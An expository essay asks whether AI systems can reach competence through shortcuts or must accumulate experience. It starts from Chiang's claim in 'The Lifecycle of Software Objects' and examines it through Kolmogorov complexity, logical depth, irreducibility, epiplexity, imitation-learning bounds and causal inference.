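# Can AI Systems Gain Competence by Shortcuts, or Must They Accumulate Experience?

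## What would count as a shortcut to competence?

Competence is reliable success at a kind of task, including cases the learner did not meet in training. People gain most of their competence from experience, which consists of observations, actions and the results of those actions, and some kinds take decades. AI researchers have long looked for quicker routes for machines. They have entered knowledge into programs by hand, trained neural networks on human-written text, and let programs practise in simulations that run faster than real time. Such a route is a shortcut if it reaches a competence with less new interaction, or in less time, than that competence originally took. Interaction is the part of experience in which the learner chooses actions and sees the results. Some people doubt that any shortcut can lead to common sense or good judgement.

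### The claim that there are none

The sharpest form of this doubt comes from fiction. In *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, Chiang (2010) describes "digients", software creatures that start out knowing almost nothing and whose owners raise them in a virtual world over many years. Late in the story, Ana Alvarado, a former zookeeper who has raised a digient, fails to sell a company on them. The company wants fluency in the real world, creativity and trustworthy judgement, and she believes that only experience produces these. To create the common sense that comes from twenty years in the world, she thinks, "you need to devote twenty years to the task". She believes nobody can assemble an equivalent set of rules of thumb faster, because experience is "algorithmically incompressible", a term from information theory for data that no program shorter than the data itself can reproduce.

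These are a character's thoughts after a bad meeting, and Chiang has written that art should take priority where accuracy would get in its way (in a foreword quoted in Eagan (2025), *Book review*). But he has made much the same claim in his own voice. In a 2010 post, reproduced in part in World of Weird Things' *when science fiction and computer science meet*, he argued that faster processors and more memory would not be enough for common sense, and that a useful AI would need many years of training. He later spoke at the Santa Fe Institute to a closed working group on science fiction and thought experiments, which he had helped organise. The record of his talk is one attendee's notes, which report that he called life experience incompressible and said there are no shortcuts.

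In the same passage, Ana concedes that anyone could take a snapshot of a raised mind, duplicate it "ad infinitum", and sell the copies cheaply or give them away. Her company also speeds up part of the upbringing. Newborn digients spend their first few months in a "hothouse", where they learn to see, move their limbs and handle solid objects. The hothouse runs so fast that this stage takes about a week. At that rate, twenty years would pass in less than two. The company slows the digients to real time only when they are ready for language and social interaction, because the people who teach them live at ordinary speed.

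Ana suggests a way round this in her sales pitch. Once there are enough digients to raise one another, she tells the company, it could run a whole society of them at hothouse speed and wait for a programmer of Alan Turing's rank to appear. She has rehearsed this often enough to sound convinced, but she is far from confident of it. Afterwards she thinks that digients left alone in a hothouse won't become productive individuals, and that somebody has to spend the time raising them. According to the attendee's notes, Chiang made the related point that a learner cannot gain from anything unintelligent what it gains from intelligent company. So a large part of the twenty years in the story is due to limits on the teachers.

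The story also connects competence to a moral question, because each copy would have lived a lifetime and would deserve some respect. But how well a system performs is a separate matter from whether it feels anything. Chiang told Crockett (2025), in *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem*, that his digients have preferences and subjective experience and that language models have neither.

### Stinson's defence, and the copy that needs no childhood

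The philosopher Catherine Stinson argues for Ana's claim in *Raising an AI Teenager*, a chapter written when GPT-4 was current. She begins by noting that engineers "train" models rather than "teach" them. On her account, training consists of quizzing a model and correcting its mistakes, so the model's only contact with the world is through questions and answers. It can repeat information but can do very little. General intelligence, she argues, would require several senses and the ability to act physically and socially. A child, for example, learns the word "cup" by drinking from one. She concludes that understanding the world takes experience of it, not just statistical information about it, and then quotes Ana's line about the twenty years.

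This argument is about the kind of experience a mind needs, so it doesn't support Ana's claim about the amount. Even if nobody can understand cups without handling some, the handling need not take twenty years or happen at human speed. One of Stinson's own examples even counts against Ana's claim. She mentions Brenden Lake's project of strapping cameras to toddlers' heads and training models on the footage, which would let a machine learn from someone else's childhood. Her picture of the narrow channel is also out of date, since current agents interact with software by running programs, reading the error messages and trying again, though they don't handle physical objects like cups.

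The most obvious reply to Ana, which Stinson does not address, is that a copy of a trained AI doesn't need its own upbringing. If one upbringing takes twenty years and a company then runs a million copies, the upbringing comes to about ten minutes per copy. Chiang accepts this. He told Boing Boing (2010) that once somebody has trained one AI, it may be possible to copy it, but that someone still has to train the first, which will be slow and difficult. On this reading, "no shortcuts" applies only to originals. That makes it a weaker claim than it sounds, because an industry that can copy its best system has to do the slow part only once. It still matters how the first system becomes competent, and whether that requires anything like an upbringing.

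### Five kinds of shortcut

A shortcut can save calendar time, new interaction with the world, or computation, and few save all three.

The oldest shortcut is to write the rules by hand. A programmer can give a household robot the rules that knives cut and that a full cup has to stay upright, and the robot needs no practice and hardly any computation to learn them. But people have to think of every rule. This is especially hard for common sense, which people rarely state. According to World of Weird Things, the obstacles that defeat a robot outside the laboratory are so obvious to people that they forget to allow for them.

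A model can learn from other people's records instead of from new interaction. If it is trained on a million forum threads about broken boilers, it can diagnose many faults without ever having touched a boiler. This also saves calendar time, because plumbers have already spent years gaining the experience. Venkatesh Rao, in his newsletter Contraptions, therefore proposes reading "AI" as "Artificial Time" that people can attach to their own minds, which is close to the opposite of Ana's view. But the method requires a lot of computation, and it cannot supply knowledge that nobody wrote down. The supply of good records may also be finite, as the reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton have argued.

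A machine can also practise faster than real time. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, played 44 million games while it learned chess, a figure that Chiang (2024) cites against it in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*. A person playing one game an hour without a break would need about five thousand years. Simulation saves only calendar time, since the program still plays more games than any human and the computing costs money. The simulator must also be accurate about whatever matters, which is easy for chess because the rules define the game completely. Chiang accepted in the Boing Boing interview that a virtual body and environment should work as well as physical ones if the simulation were detailed enough, so he objects to the speed rather than to simulation itself.

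Another possible shortcut is to learn more from each trial, which researchers call sample efficiency. Chiang's 2024 essay gives the example of a 2019 experiment in which researchers taught rats to drive small plastic vehicles towards food. The rats became proficient after 24 five-minute sessions, or two hours in all. The contrast with AlphaZero is striking but a little unfair, because the rats had evolved brains and a lifetime of moving towards food, while AlphaZero started with only the rules. *State2State* (2026) describes a machine version of the idea, called Agent Early Experience, which starts from a record of an expert doing a task. At each step, the method restores the situation, tries several actions that the expert did not take, and has a language model compare the results and write down why the expert's choice was better. The agent then trains on the explanation together with the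 expert's action. This yields many lessons from one demonstration, but it requires extra computation and extra steps in an environment that can be rewound, which is possible in a software sandbox but not in a hospital ward.

Copying a system that has already learned saves the most work. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers of the coding agent Composer 2 started with an existing model, Kimi K2.5, trained it further on a large body of data that was mostly code, and then let it practise coding tasks by trial and error. They did not have to repeat the work of training Kimi K2.5. But a copy also has the faults of its original, and it knows only what the original knew when it was copied. It still has to learn everything particular to its new job.

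### How a current agent is made

An AI agent is a language model inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and a way to act. Its developers combine most of these shortcuts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on two models that anyone can download, describes a typical sequence.

Training begins with pretraining. The model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion of them. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. This is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 6.9 for a probability of one in a thousand. After each batch of text, the training program shifts all the weights slightly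 in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. Pretraining is the shortcut by way of records, but it is not sample-efficient. DeepSeek used 33 trillion tokens, which a person reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need very roughly 190,000 years to read.

Reinforcement learning comes next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a loop in which the agent acts in an environment, gets feedback, and learns which actions led to good results. The agent learns from its own interaction, usually in software that many copies can use at the same time. DeepSeek first fine-tuned separate versions of its model on good examples from one field each, such as mathematics, coding or agent work, and then trained each version with reinforcement learning. In the algorithm it used, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and training makes the attempts that scored above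 the group's average more likely and the others less likely. *GEAR* (2026) points out that an agent's whole attempt typically receives a single number for overall success, which does not show which of perhaps hundreds of steps deserved the credit.

Distillation passes competence from one model to another. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines it as gathering a teacher model's outputs and training a student to mimic them. *ZeroHero* (2026) applies it to a very small agent, with at most 50 million weights. A larger model first works through the tasks, the student learns to imitate only the successful runs, and then the student practises in the same environment for reward. DeepSeek used a variant to merge its specialist models into one. The student writes its own answers, and the training program compares the probability the student gave each token with the probability a specialist would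 have given it. The penalty is the average of log(*p*<sub>student</sub> / *p*<sub>teacher</sub>) over the student's own text, where the теacher is the specialist, so it grows when the student gives high probability to tokens that the teacher gives low probability. Each token gets its own correction, whereas reinforcement learning might give one score for the whole attempt. Distillation also bears on Ana's problem with the teachers, because a teacher that is itself a model does not have to work at human speed.

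The weights then stay fixed, and the agent learns on the job through in-context learning, which means it does better because of material in its current input. If it is given a firm's style guide and three past reports, the fourth it writes will probably look right. Both DeepSeek-V4 models accept a million tokens of input, the length of several long novels, and *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) lists the same capacity for Moonshot's Kimi K3. In-context learning needs very few examples and no retraining, but the agent loses what it learned once the input is gone, unless the harness has saved a note.

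### Judgement, common sense and adaptability

Ana treats several abilities as one, but a shortcut that works for one of them may fail for another. An agent that runs a clinic's front desk, for example, needs common sense, the everyday knowledge of how things and people behave, to see that a patient who writes "stuck on the motorway" is asking for a later appointment. It also needs judgement, which is the ability to choose well when rules and instructions don't settle what to do. It would use judgement if two worried patients wanted the last free slot and the clinic had no policy. And if the clinic changes its booking software over the weekend, the agent needs adaptability, the ability to become competent in an unfamiliar setting after little contact with it.

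Records look most promising as a source of common sense. People seldom state it outright, but billions of them act on it and write about what they did, so their writing reflects it. Judgement is harder to get from records or graded practice, since the results of a difficult decision often arrive late or never, and nobody can say what the other choice would have led to. No amount of knowledge about known settings makes a system adaptable, because adaptability is tested in settings that knowledge doesn't cover. Chiang borrows a distinction from the computer scientist François Chollet, who defines skill as how well one performs a task and intelligence as how efficiently one gains new skills. Chiang judged AlphaZero highly skilled but not very intelligent by that standard.

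His other example, from 2024, is a self-driving car that has trained on millions of miles of road and still crashes into an overturned trailer, when a person in a first driving lesson would know to stop. He used it to show how far machines had to go, but it also shows that the abilities depend on one another. The learner knows to stop because of some seventeen years of experience with large solid objects. What looks like quick adaptation is partly old common sense applied to a new task, so a machine that got its common sense from records might adapt faster as well.

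## Is experience incompressible in the mathematical sense?

"Algorithmically incompressible", the term Chiang's character Ana uses for experience, has an exact meaning, so it is possible to check whether it supports her claim about the twenty years. Write everything, programs included, as strings of bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x* is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x* and then halts:

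*K*(*x*) = min { |*p*| : *U*(*p*) = *x* }

Here *U* is the computer that runs the programs and |*p*| is the length of program *p* in bits. Changing the programming language changes *K*(*x*) by at most a fixed amount, because a program can begin with a translator from one language to the other. A million repetitions of "01" have very low complexity, since a one-line loop prints them. For an incompressible string, *K*(*x*) is close to the string's length.

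Most strings are incompressible, which can be proved by counting. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the proof for languages in which no program is the beginning of another. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> strings of *n* bits, but such a language has at most 2<sup>*n*−*c*</sup> programs of *n* − *c* bits or fewer, and each program outputs at most one string. So at most one string in 2<sup>*c*</sup> can be compressed by *c* bits or more. That is about one in a thousand for 10 bits and one in a million for 20.

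A complete recording of somebody's first twenty years would probably be largely incompressible. It would contain a vast amount of accidental detail, such as the position of every raindrop on a window, that no short program could reproduce. But Ana's claim is about the competence those years produce, which doesn't include the recording.

### A skill keeps only the regularities

If a coin that lands heads 70% of the time is flipped 10,000 times, the record is a string of 10,000 bits, which compresses a little because heads outnumber tails. Each flip carries −0.7 log<sub>2</sub> 0.7 − 0.3 log<sub>2</sub> 0.3 ≈ 0.88 bits on average, so no method can compress a typical record much below 8,800 bits. But someone betting on the next flip needs only the figure 70%, which fits in seven bits because there are 101 whole percentages and seven bits can represent 128 values. The bettor's knowledge is more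 than a thousand times shorter than the shortest exact record of the experience behind it. Nearly all the rest of the record specifies which flips came up heads, which doesn't help predict the next one.

The first person to learn the coin's bias has to watch many flips. The typical error in the estimate after *n* flips is √(0.7 × 0.3 / *n*), which is 4.6 percentage points after 100 flips and 0.46 after 10,000, so each extra decimal digit of precision takes a hundred times as many flips. This need for experience has little to do with incompressibility, since a fair coin produces the least compressible record of all and there is almost nothing to learn from it. Once one person knows the figure, they can tell someone else in a second.

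Human competence takes many more bits to describe than a single percentage, but the same division applies. Statisticians describe data in two parts. The model *H* takes *L*(*H*) bits, and whatever it leaves unexplained takes −log<sub>2</sub> *P*(*x* | *H*) bits. The best model minimizes the total. For the coin, the model takes about seven bits and the unexplained part about 8,800. A skill corresponds to the model, while Ana's term applies mostly to the unexplained part.

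### Logical depth

A competence that is short to describe might still take a long time to work out. In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett introduced a measure of this called logical depth, which is roughly the time a computer needs to produce an object from a near-shortest description of it. A long row of zeros is shallow, because a short program prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow, because its shortest program just contains the string and prints it. A deep object has a short description but takes a long time to compute from it.

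The exact definition has two parameters. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, Bennett (2012) calls an object *d*-deep with *s* bits of significance if every program that computes it in fewer than *d* steps can be compressed by at least *s* bits. The parameter *s* is necessary because a program that stores an object verbatim can always print it at once. If the object is deep, such a program is far longer than it needs to be. Bennett treats the extra length as ad hoc assumptions in an explanation of how the object arose.

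Games show the difference between length and depth. The rules of chess take a few hundred bytes, as Finzi and colleagues note. The minimax method, which follows every move and reply to the end of the game and then works backwards, is also a short program. Together they determine perfect play, so a table of the best move in every position has a tiny Kolmogorov complexity. But minimax's running time grows exponentially with the size of the board, and completing it for chess is far beyond any existing computer. This doesn't quite prove that the table is deep, because there might be a program that is both short and fast.

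Some games have a shortcut. In one, two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A player who faces one, two or three stones wins, and a player who faces four loses. One can work out each larger pile from the smaller ones, which takes a million steps for a million stones. But the losing piles are exactly the multiples of four, so a single division gives the same answer. Nobody has found a similar rule for chess.

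AlphaZero's 44 million practice games are also highly compressible. A short program containing the rules, the learning method and a starting number for the random choices could regenerate them all, but it would have to repeat thousands of hours of work on Google's AI chips. A learner's experience can therefore be compressible and still slow to produce, so Ana's case would have been stronger if she had called experience deep.

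Her case would then rest on Bennett's slow growth law. A fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast process that uses chance can do so only with low probability. Suppose that a short, fast program *q* turns a shallow object *x* into *y*. Because *x* is shallow, some fast, nearly incompressible program *p* outputs it. Running *p* and then *q* outputs *y* quickly. If *y* were deep, this combined program would be compressible by many bits. Since *q* is short, most of that saving would have to come from *p*, which can barely be compressed, so *y* cannot be deep. A random process might guess the missing bits, but the chance of guessing *s* bits correctly is only 2<sup>−*s*</sup>.

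The argument fails if *q* is long, because a fast program can output a deep object that it already contains. Bennett illustrates this with a flask of sterile nutrient. The second law of thermodynamics would allow the nutrient to turn into a bacterial culture, but the slow growth law makes this overwhelmingly unlikely to happen quickly. If a single bacterium is added, the flask soon fills with bacteria. Replication leaves the culture hardly any deeper than the first bacterium.

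### Systems that nobody can predict by formula

Some processes may have no shortcut like dividing by four. Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science*, calls a system computationally irreducible if predicting it requires almost as many steps as the system itself takes. He contrasts this with an idealised planet, for which a formula gives the position at any date without tracing the orbit in between. Many of his examples are cellular automata. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is black or white, and its colour at the next step depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a colour to each, so there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 possible rules.

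If human affairs are irreducible, no formula can replace going through them, which sounds a lot like Ana's view. But irreducibility sets a minimum number of steps for a prediction, and a faster machine gets through them sooner. Irreducibility also concerns exact prediction, which a competent person seldom needs. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the air in an office, where the path of each of about 10<sup>25</sup> molecules becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. A heating engineer can ignore the paths and work with temperature and pressure.

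Cellular automata allow a more systematic test. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block one coarse value, and searched for a second automaton that would predict the coarse values without tracking the individual cells. They found one for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random, but if one marks a block of three cells as 1 only when all three are 1, the marks follow rule 128, which soon settles into a steady state.

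The figure of 240 overstates the method's success, since some of the coarse versions are as complicated as the originals and others are empty. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew had been proven irreducible. In one of its coarse versions, every cell goes blank after a single step, which is easy to predict but not useful. They found no coarse version for 16 rules, including rule 30, and could not tell whether a larger search would have found one. So an irreducible system may or may not have useful approximations, and a learner has to look for them to find out. A useful approximation can leave out detail, as when a manager may foresee that two colleagues will clash without knowing what either will say.

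### What a learner with limited computing can extract

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so it treats the rules of chess and perfect play as nearly the same information. Finzi and colleagues therefore put a time limit on the two-part description. Among all programs that can assign probabilities to the data *X* within *T* steps, they choose the program *P* that minimises

|*P*| + E[log<sub>2</sub> 1/*P*(*X*)]

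where E is the average over possible data. The length of the winning program is the epiplexity of the data, which measures the structure that a learner with that much computing can extract. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks like noise to such a learner. More computing can move information from one part to the other.

Finzi and colleagues estimated both quantities by training small language models to predict a row of 64 automaton cells 48 steps ahead. Rule 15 produces periodic patterns, which the models learned almost immediately, so its output had little of either quantity. The models made no progress on rule 30, so its output was just noise to them. On rule 54, their errors fell slowly and kept falling, which indicates a lot of learnable structure, even though this rule, like the other two, takes only eight bits to write down.

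A second experiment with rule 54 suggests what the structure consists of. Some models predicted the row 64 steps ahead directly, while others first wrote out the rows in between. With little compute, the direct models did better. Finzi and colleagues think these models learned to recognise gliders, which are patterns that travel along the row, and learned what happens when gliders collide. Above a certain amount of compute, the models that wrote out the steps suddenly did better and the measured epiplexity dropped, probably because they had learned the eight-bit rule and were simply applying it.

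This gives some support to Ana's remark about rules of thumb. A mind that can't calculate what will happen from basic laws needs a large stock of approximate patterns, and that stock can be far bigger than the laws. But the models acquired their patterns from examples, as fast as their hardware allowed.

How much a model learns from the same experience can also depend on how the data is ordered. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same online chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final board and one with the final board first. Putting the board first made the games harder to predict and raised their epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, both kinds of model solved chess puzzles equally well, but those trained with the board first were much more accurate at judging which side was ahead. Higher epiplexity doesn't guarantee such a gain, because the extra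 structure may be irrelevant to the task.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to describe a trained network in far fewer bits than its weights take up. A teacher network learns from real data. A student network generates its own practice examples, and the teacher selects which of them the student trains on. Anyone who has the student's starting point can regenerate the examples, so a description of the student needs to list only the selections, which take few bits when the two networks nearly agree. In tests on text and images, the description took between a tenth and a hundredth as many bits per token as the data itself. For language models trained on the usual 20 tokens per weight, it took about one bit per weight. With datasets of equal size, the student learned the most structure from text, less from images and very little from random strings.

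These descriptions are slow to unpack because a computer has to replay the training to recover the student, which takes about as much computation as training normally does. The weights are a longer description but can be used immediately. Logical depth is based on this trade-off between length and time, but the trade-off doesn't show that trained networks are logically deep, since a short description that unpacks faster might exist.

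If computation can stand in for experience, experience should also save computation. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, prove a version of this for tasks where a program can check any proposed answer. Such a task requires no experience in principle, because a solver could try every possible answer until one passed. Past data shortens the search, and the largest possible saving is

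log<sub>2</sub>(speed-up) = *I*(*h* : *D*)

where *I*(*h* : *D*) is the algorithmic information that the data *D* shares with the solution *h*. Twenty shared bits would make the search about a million times shorter. The theorem needs a reliable checker, though, and most questions of judgement don't have one.

### Steps and years

Depth sets a minimum number of computing steps, but the time they take depends on the speed of the brain or machine that runs them. Suppose, for illustration, that growing up takes a hundred successive steps a second for twenty years, or about 63 billion steps. A machine that took a microsecond over each would finish in less than 18 hours. Each step might involve billions of brain cells at once, so the machine would need a great deal of hardware working in parallel. *Natural Complexity, Computational Complexity and Depth* (2011) uses a variant called parallel depth,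 which counts the steps that remain however many processors share the work. The 18-hour figure leaves out time spent waiting for other people or for physical events, which these theorems don't cover.

Copying a deep object takes little computation, and the slow growth law allows this because the original is already deep. The law also allows fast learning from human writing, which may carry the results of long computation by the people who wrote it. Bennett observes that even a single DNA molecule contains evidence of the biosphere's long history. By the same reasoning, a newborn child is already a deep object, and some of the depth in an adult's judgement may date from before the adult was born.

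No one has measured the depth of human judgement. Nobody knows how to write judgement down as a string, and *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) points out that depth is not computable even for strings. According to Bennett, it takes exponential effort to prove that a deep object is deep, and nobody can prove that a shallow one is shallow. We therefore don't know whether twenty years of growing up involves computation that no learner could skip, or whether much of it is repetition.

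## When must a learner act for itself instead of watching others?

Theorems about depth deal with the number of computing steps, but competence can also require trials in the world. The number of trials depends heavily on what the learner gets to see. For example, a lock with four buttons might open after ten correct presses in a row. There are 4<sup>10</sup> = 1,048,576 possible sequences, so someone who finds out only whether the lock opened may need that many tries. If a light confirms each correct press, 40 tries are enough, four for each position. Someone who watches the owner open the lock needs only one try.

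Watching someone open the lock takes the least effort, but it teaches only that lock's combination. If the owner changes the combination, someone who only memorised the old one has to start again, but someone who knows how to use the light can find the new one in at most 40 tries.

### How small slips add up

Imitation learning means learning from demonstrations. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, records the action an expert took in each situation and trains a model to predict the action from the situation. The result is a policy, a rule that picks an action in every situation. Pretraining on human text has the same form, with the next token as the action.

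A policy's actions affect which situations it meets next, and this can make small errors expensive. Suppose that a policy errs with probability *ε* per step in situations like those in the demonstrations. Over *T* steps one might expect about *εT* mistakes. But a slip can take the learner somewhere the expert never went, and there it may get every remaining step wrong. A slip at the first step then costs *T* steps, a slip at the second costs *T* − 1, and so on. The expected cost is

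*εT* + *ε*(1 − *ε*)(*T* − 1) + *ε*(1 − *ε*)<sup>2</sup>(*T* − 2) + … ≤ *εT*(*T* + 1)/2

which grows with the square of *T*. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound of this kind: if each step costs between 0 and 1, the learner's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most *εT*<sup>2</sup>. With one error per thousand steps, the sum above comes to 4.9 bad steps in a task of 100 steps and about 19 in a task of 200. A learner that recovered immediately from each slip would average 0.1 and 0.2.

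*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) describes two video games in which programs trained on demonstrations failed in situations the demonstrations didn't cover. In a kart race on a track floating in space, a program learned to steer from a person's laps. Extra laps did not reduce its falls, because the laps were all much alike and didn't show how to recover from a bad position. In Super Mario Bros., the learner copied a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. Mario often got stuck right against obstacles, because the learner had no example of what to do there.

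Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), also trains the learner on the situations its own mistakes lead to. The learner first trains on ordinary demonstrations. It then performs the task itself, and the expert records what they would have done in each situation it reached. The learner retrains on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart no longer fell off the track.

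DAgger's extra loss is on the order of *uTε*, where *u* is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, *u* stays small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to *T*. If a mistake is irreversible, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the extra loss can again grow with *T*². The guarantee also assumes that some policy available to the learner does well in the situations the learner reaches, and that the number of training rounds grows roughly with *uT*.

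DAgger also takes up the expert's time. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes a variant called ThriftyDAgger, in which the robot requests help only in unfamiliar or risky situations. The robot treats a situation as unfamiliar if several versions of its policy produce conflicting actions, and as risky if its estimated chance of finishing the task is low. So DAgger requires interaction, but the learner doesn't have to work everything out alone.

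### When plain imitation is enough

The squared penalty is less general than it looks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed behaviour cloning with the −log *p* penalty that pretraining also uses. Instead of starting from an error rate per step, they bounded the probability that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a whole run. A learner that never departs never reaches an unfamiliar situation, and a departure can cost at most *R*, the largest possible total reward. For an expert that always does the same thing in the same situation, they proved that with probability 1 − *δ* the learner's loss is at most

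8*R* ln(2*N*/*δ*) / *n*

where *n* is the number of demonstrations and *N* is the number of policies the learner is choosing among. The length of the task matters only through *R*, which is at most *T* if each step pays at most one. With a million candidate policies and *δ* = 0.05, the bound is about 140*R*/*n*. About 14,000 demonstrations then guarantee a loss of no more than 1% of *R*, whether the task takes ten steps or ten thousand.

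This result holds only if the expert's policy is among the candidates and the learner uses the same weights at every step, as language models do. If the learner has a separate rule for each step, *N* grows so fast with *T* that the quadratic dependence on *T* returns. Foster and colleagues proved that when both conditions hold, no method of querying the expert can do better in general. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) had already shown that DAgger cannot beat behaviour cloning in the worst case.

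In experiments by Foster and colleagues, the loss grew with the length of the task when the learner had to close brackets in the right order, but not when it controlled a simulated walking figure or played an Atari game. They attribute the growth to the expert's policy, which had to become more complex as the bracket sequences got longer.

Copying a continuous action, such as the force a robot applies at a joint, is harder than copying a button press, because the imitator's force will always be slightly off. If a deviation of one millimetre grew by 10% per step, it would reach almost 14 metres after 100 steps. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that if the physical system can be unstable, any method that sees only the expert's runs will, in the worst case, make errors that grow exponentially with the number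 of steps, *T*.

They found that trouble can arise even in stable systems, where deviations die out on their own. The imitator lacks information about how the system responds, and a correction that steadies one system may destabilise another that fits the same demonstrations. Their proof for stable systems covers only simple imitators, whose actions vary smoothly with the situation and involve at most a fixed amount of random noise. In a simulation, policies that committed to several actions at a time did better. Behaviour cloning also works if the demonstrations are varied enough, so a good set of records can replace some of the learner's own practice. The walking figure also had continuous actions but showed no such growth, which suggests that exponential growth is not typical.

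The assumption that the learner can represent the expert's policy often fails when a small model imitates a large one, as in distillation. An expert may choose arbitrarily between equally good actions, and a small network may be unable to reproduce those choices even if it can learn how good each action is. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) tested this case in four simulated control tasks, using an expert network with two layers of 64 units and learners with between 2 and 64 units per layer. Behaviour cloning and DAgger both performed well with full-size learners but got worse as the learners shrank. A new method, OVI, learns the values of actions and queries the expert about situations the learner itself has reached. It performed well even with two units per layer.

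Viano and colleagues also proved that a learner in this position needs the interaction. Without it, if the learner can represent only the values, the number of demonstrations it needs in the worst case grows in proportion to the number of possible situations, even for two-step tasks.

### Seeing and doing

An imitator can do well without knowing why the expert's actions work. To improve on the expert, it has to know what would happen if it did something else. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: which things occur together (association), what happens if somebody does something (intervention), and what would have happened if somebody had acted differently (counterfactuals). Data about one level are generally not enough to answer questions about a higher one.

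Suppose a heating company has records of 1,000 boiler faults. Its dispatchers gave half the customers advice by phone and sent an engineer to the other half. They sent engineers mostly to faults that sounded serious, but didn't write down how serious each one sounded.

| | Phone advice | Home visit |
|---|---|---|
| Minor faults | 360 of 400 fixed (90%) | 95 of 100 fixed (95%) |
| Serious faults | 30 of 100 fixed (30%) | 200 of 400 fixed (50%) |
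| All faults, as in the records | 390 of 500 fixed (78%) | 295 of 500 fixed (59%) |
| Expected if every customer got it | 60% | 72.5% |

Visits work better for both kinds of fault, but they look worse overall because engineers got the hard cases. A learner with only the company's records sees the third row and wrongly concludes that phone advice works better. In Pearl's notation, *P*(fixed | phone) is 0.78, while *P*(fixed | do(phone)) is 0.60. A million more records of the same kind would not correct the mistake. The company could correct it by choosing between phone and visit at random for a few hundred calls, or by recording how serious each fault sounded.

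In *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, Yu (2026) distinguishes two reasons why records may not show what an action does. They may leave out something that influenced both the choice and the outcome, as the boiler records do, or they may contain no case in which anybody tried the action. Yu constructs a set of two-action problems in which any learner that has only the records must do badly on at least one, however many records it has, but a single informative trial is enough to find the best action.

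Some robot controllers first predict what will happen next, often as video, and then infer the action that goes with it. Yu proves that with ideal training on demonstrations, such a controller chooses each action as often as the demonstrator did, just as behaviour cloning does. To outperform the demonstrator, it would have to predict the result of each possible action and compare the results.

### Learning to experiment from records

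Pearl has argued that machine learning systems that only fit observed data are limited to the level of association. That would seem to include language models after pretraining. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) reply that a system can learn how to experiment from records of others' experiments, and then run its own when it needs to.

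One study used five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed in every episode. An expert program first set each variable in turn and observed the effects, then chose the action that would most increase a given target. The learner trained only by predicting the expert's actions. D never affected E in the training data, but it had the strongest influence on E in the test, where the learner could act for itself. The learner carried out the experiments, used the new link, and scored close to the best possible. Its choices matched the optimal ones more closely than did simple rules such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value.

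In a version with ten variables, only five mattered in each episode, and a cue showed which. The learner experimented on the right five even when it had never seen that combination in training, so it had learned more than a fixed sequence of actions.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict text. In a text game, one hidden property (colour, shape or texture) determined which object earned a reward. After four worked examples in which the answer was always one of two properties, the model could experiment to discover when the third was the answer, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. Human writing contains a lot of similar material, such as scientific papers and accounts of tracking down a bug. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the results of an experiment are still causal evidence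 for somebody who only reads about them.

The reply holds only if the training data show people intervening and what followed, and if the system can intervene later, since observation alone was not enough in the test. The test also used small causal structures with few possible experiments. Lampinen and colleagues expect systems that also train through their own actions to be more robust. Still, the system in the test learned how to experiment from records of others' interventions, and had to act for itself only when it was used on a new causal structure.

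### When interaction is unavoidable

Records can also fail because nobody got far enough to see what mattered. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, proved a lower bound for records made by a policy that somebody fixed in advance, without knowing the environment. With *S* situations, *A* actions and *H* steps, a learner may need on the order of

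*A*<sup>min(*S*−1, *H*)</sup> / *ε*<sup>2</sup>

recorded episodes to find a policy within *ε* of the best, where *ε* is now a shortfall in reward. The proof uses a combination lock. With four buttons and ten steps, random presses produce the whole combination about once in a million attempts. The light might have come on after every correct press, but a policy fixed in advance can't use it to choose the next one. A learner that responds to the light needs at most 40 tries.

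Starting with a good policy does not remove the problem, because someone with a decent routine may never try the steps that lead to a better one. The bound is small, though, if there are few steps or few situations. It also doesn't apply to records by someone who has already solved the task, such as a manual that gives the combination to a lock. Much human writing records such solutions, so the bound matters most for tasks nobody has solved yet.

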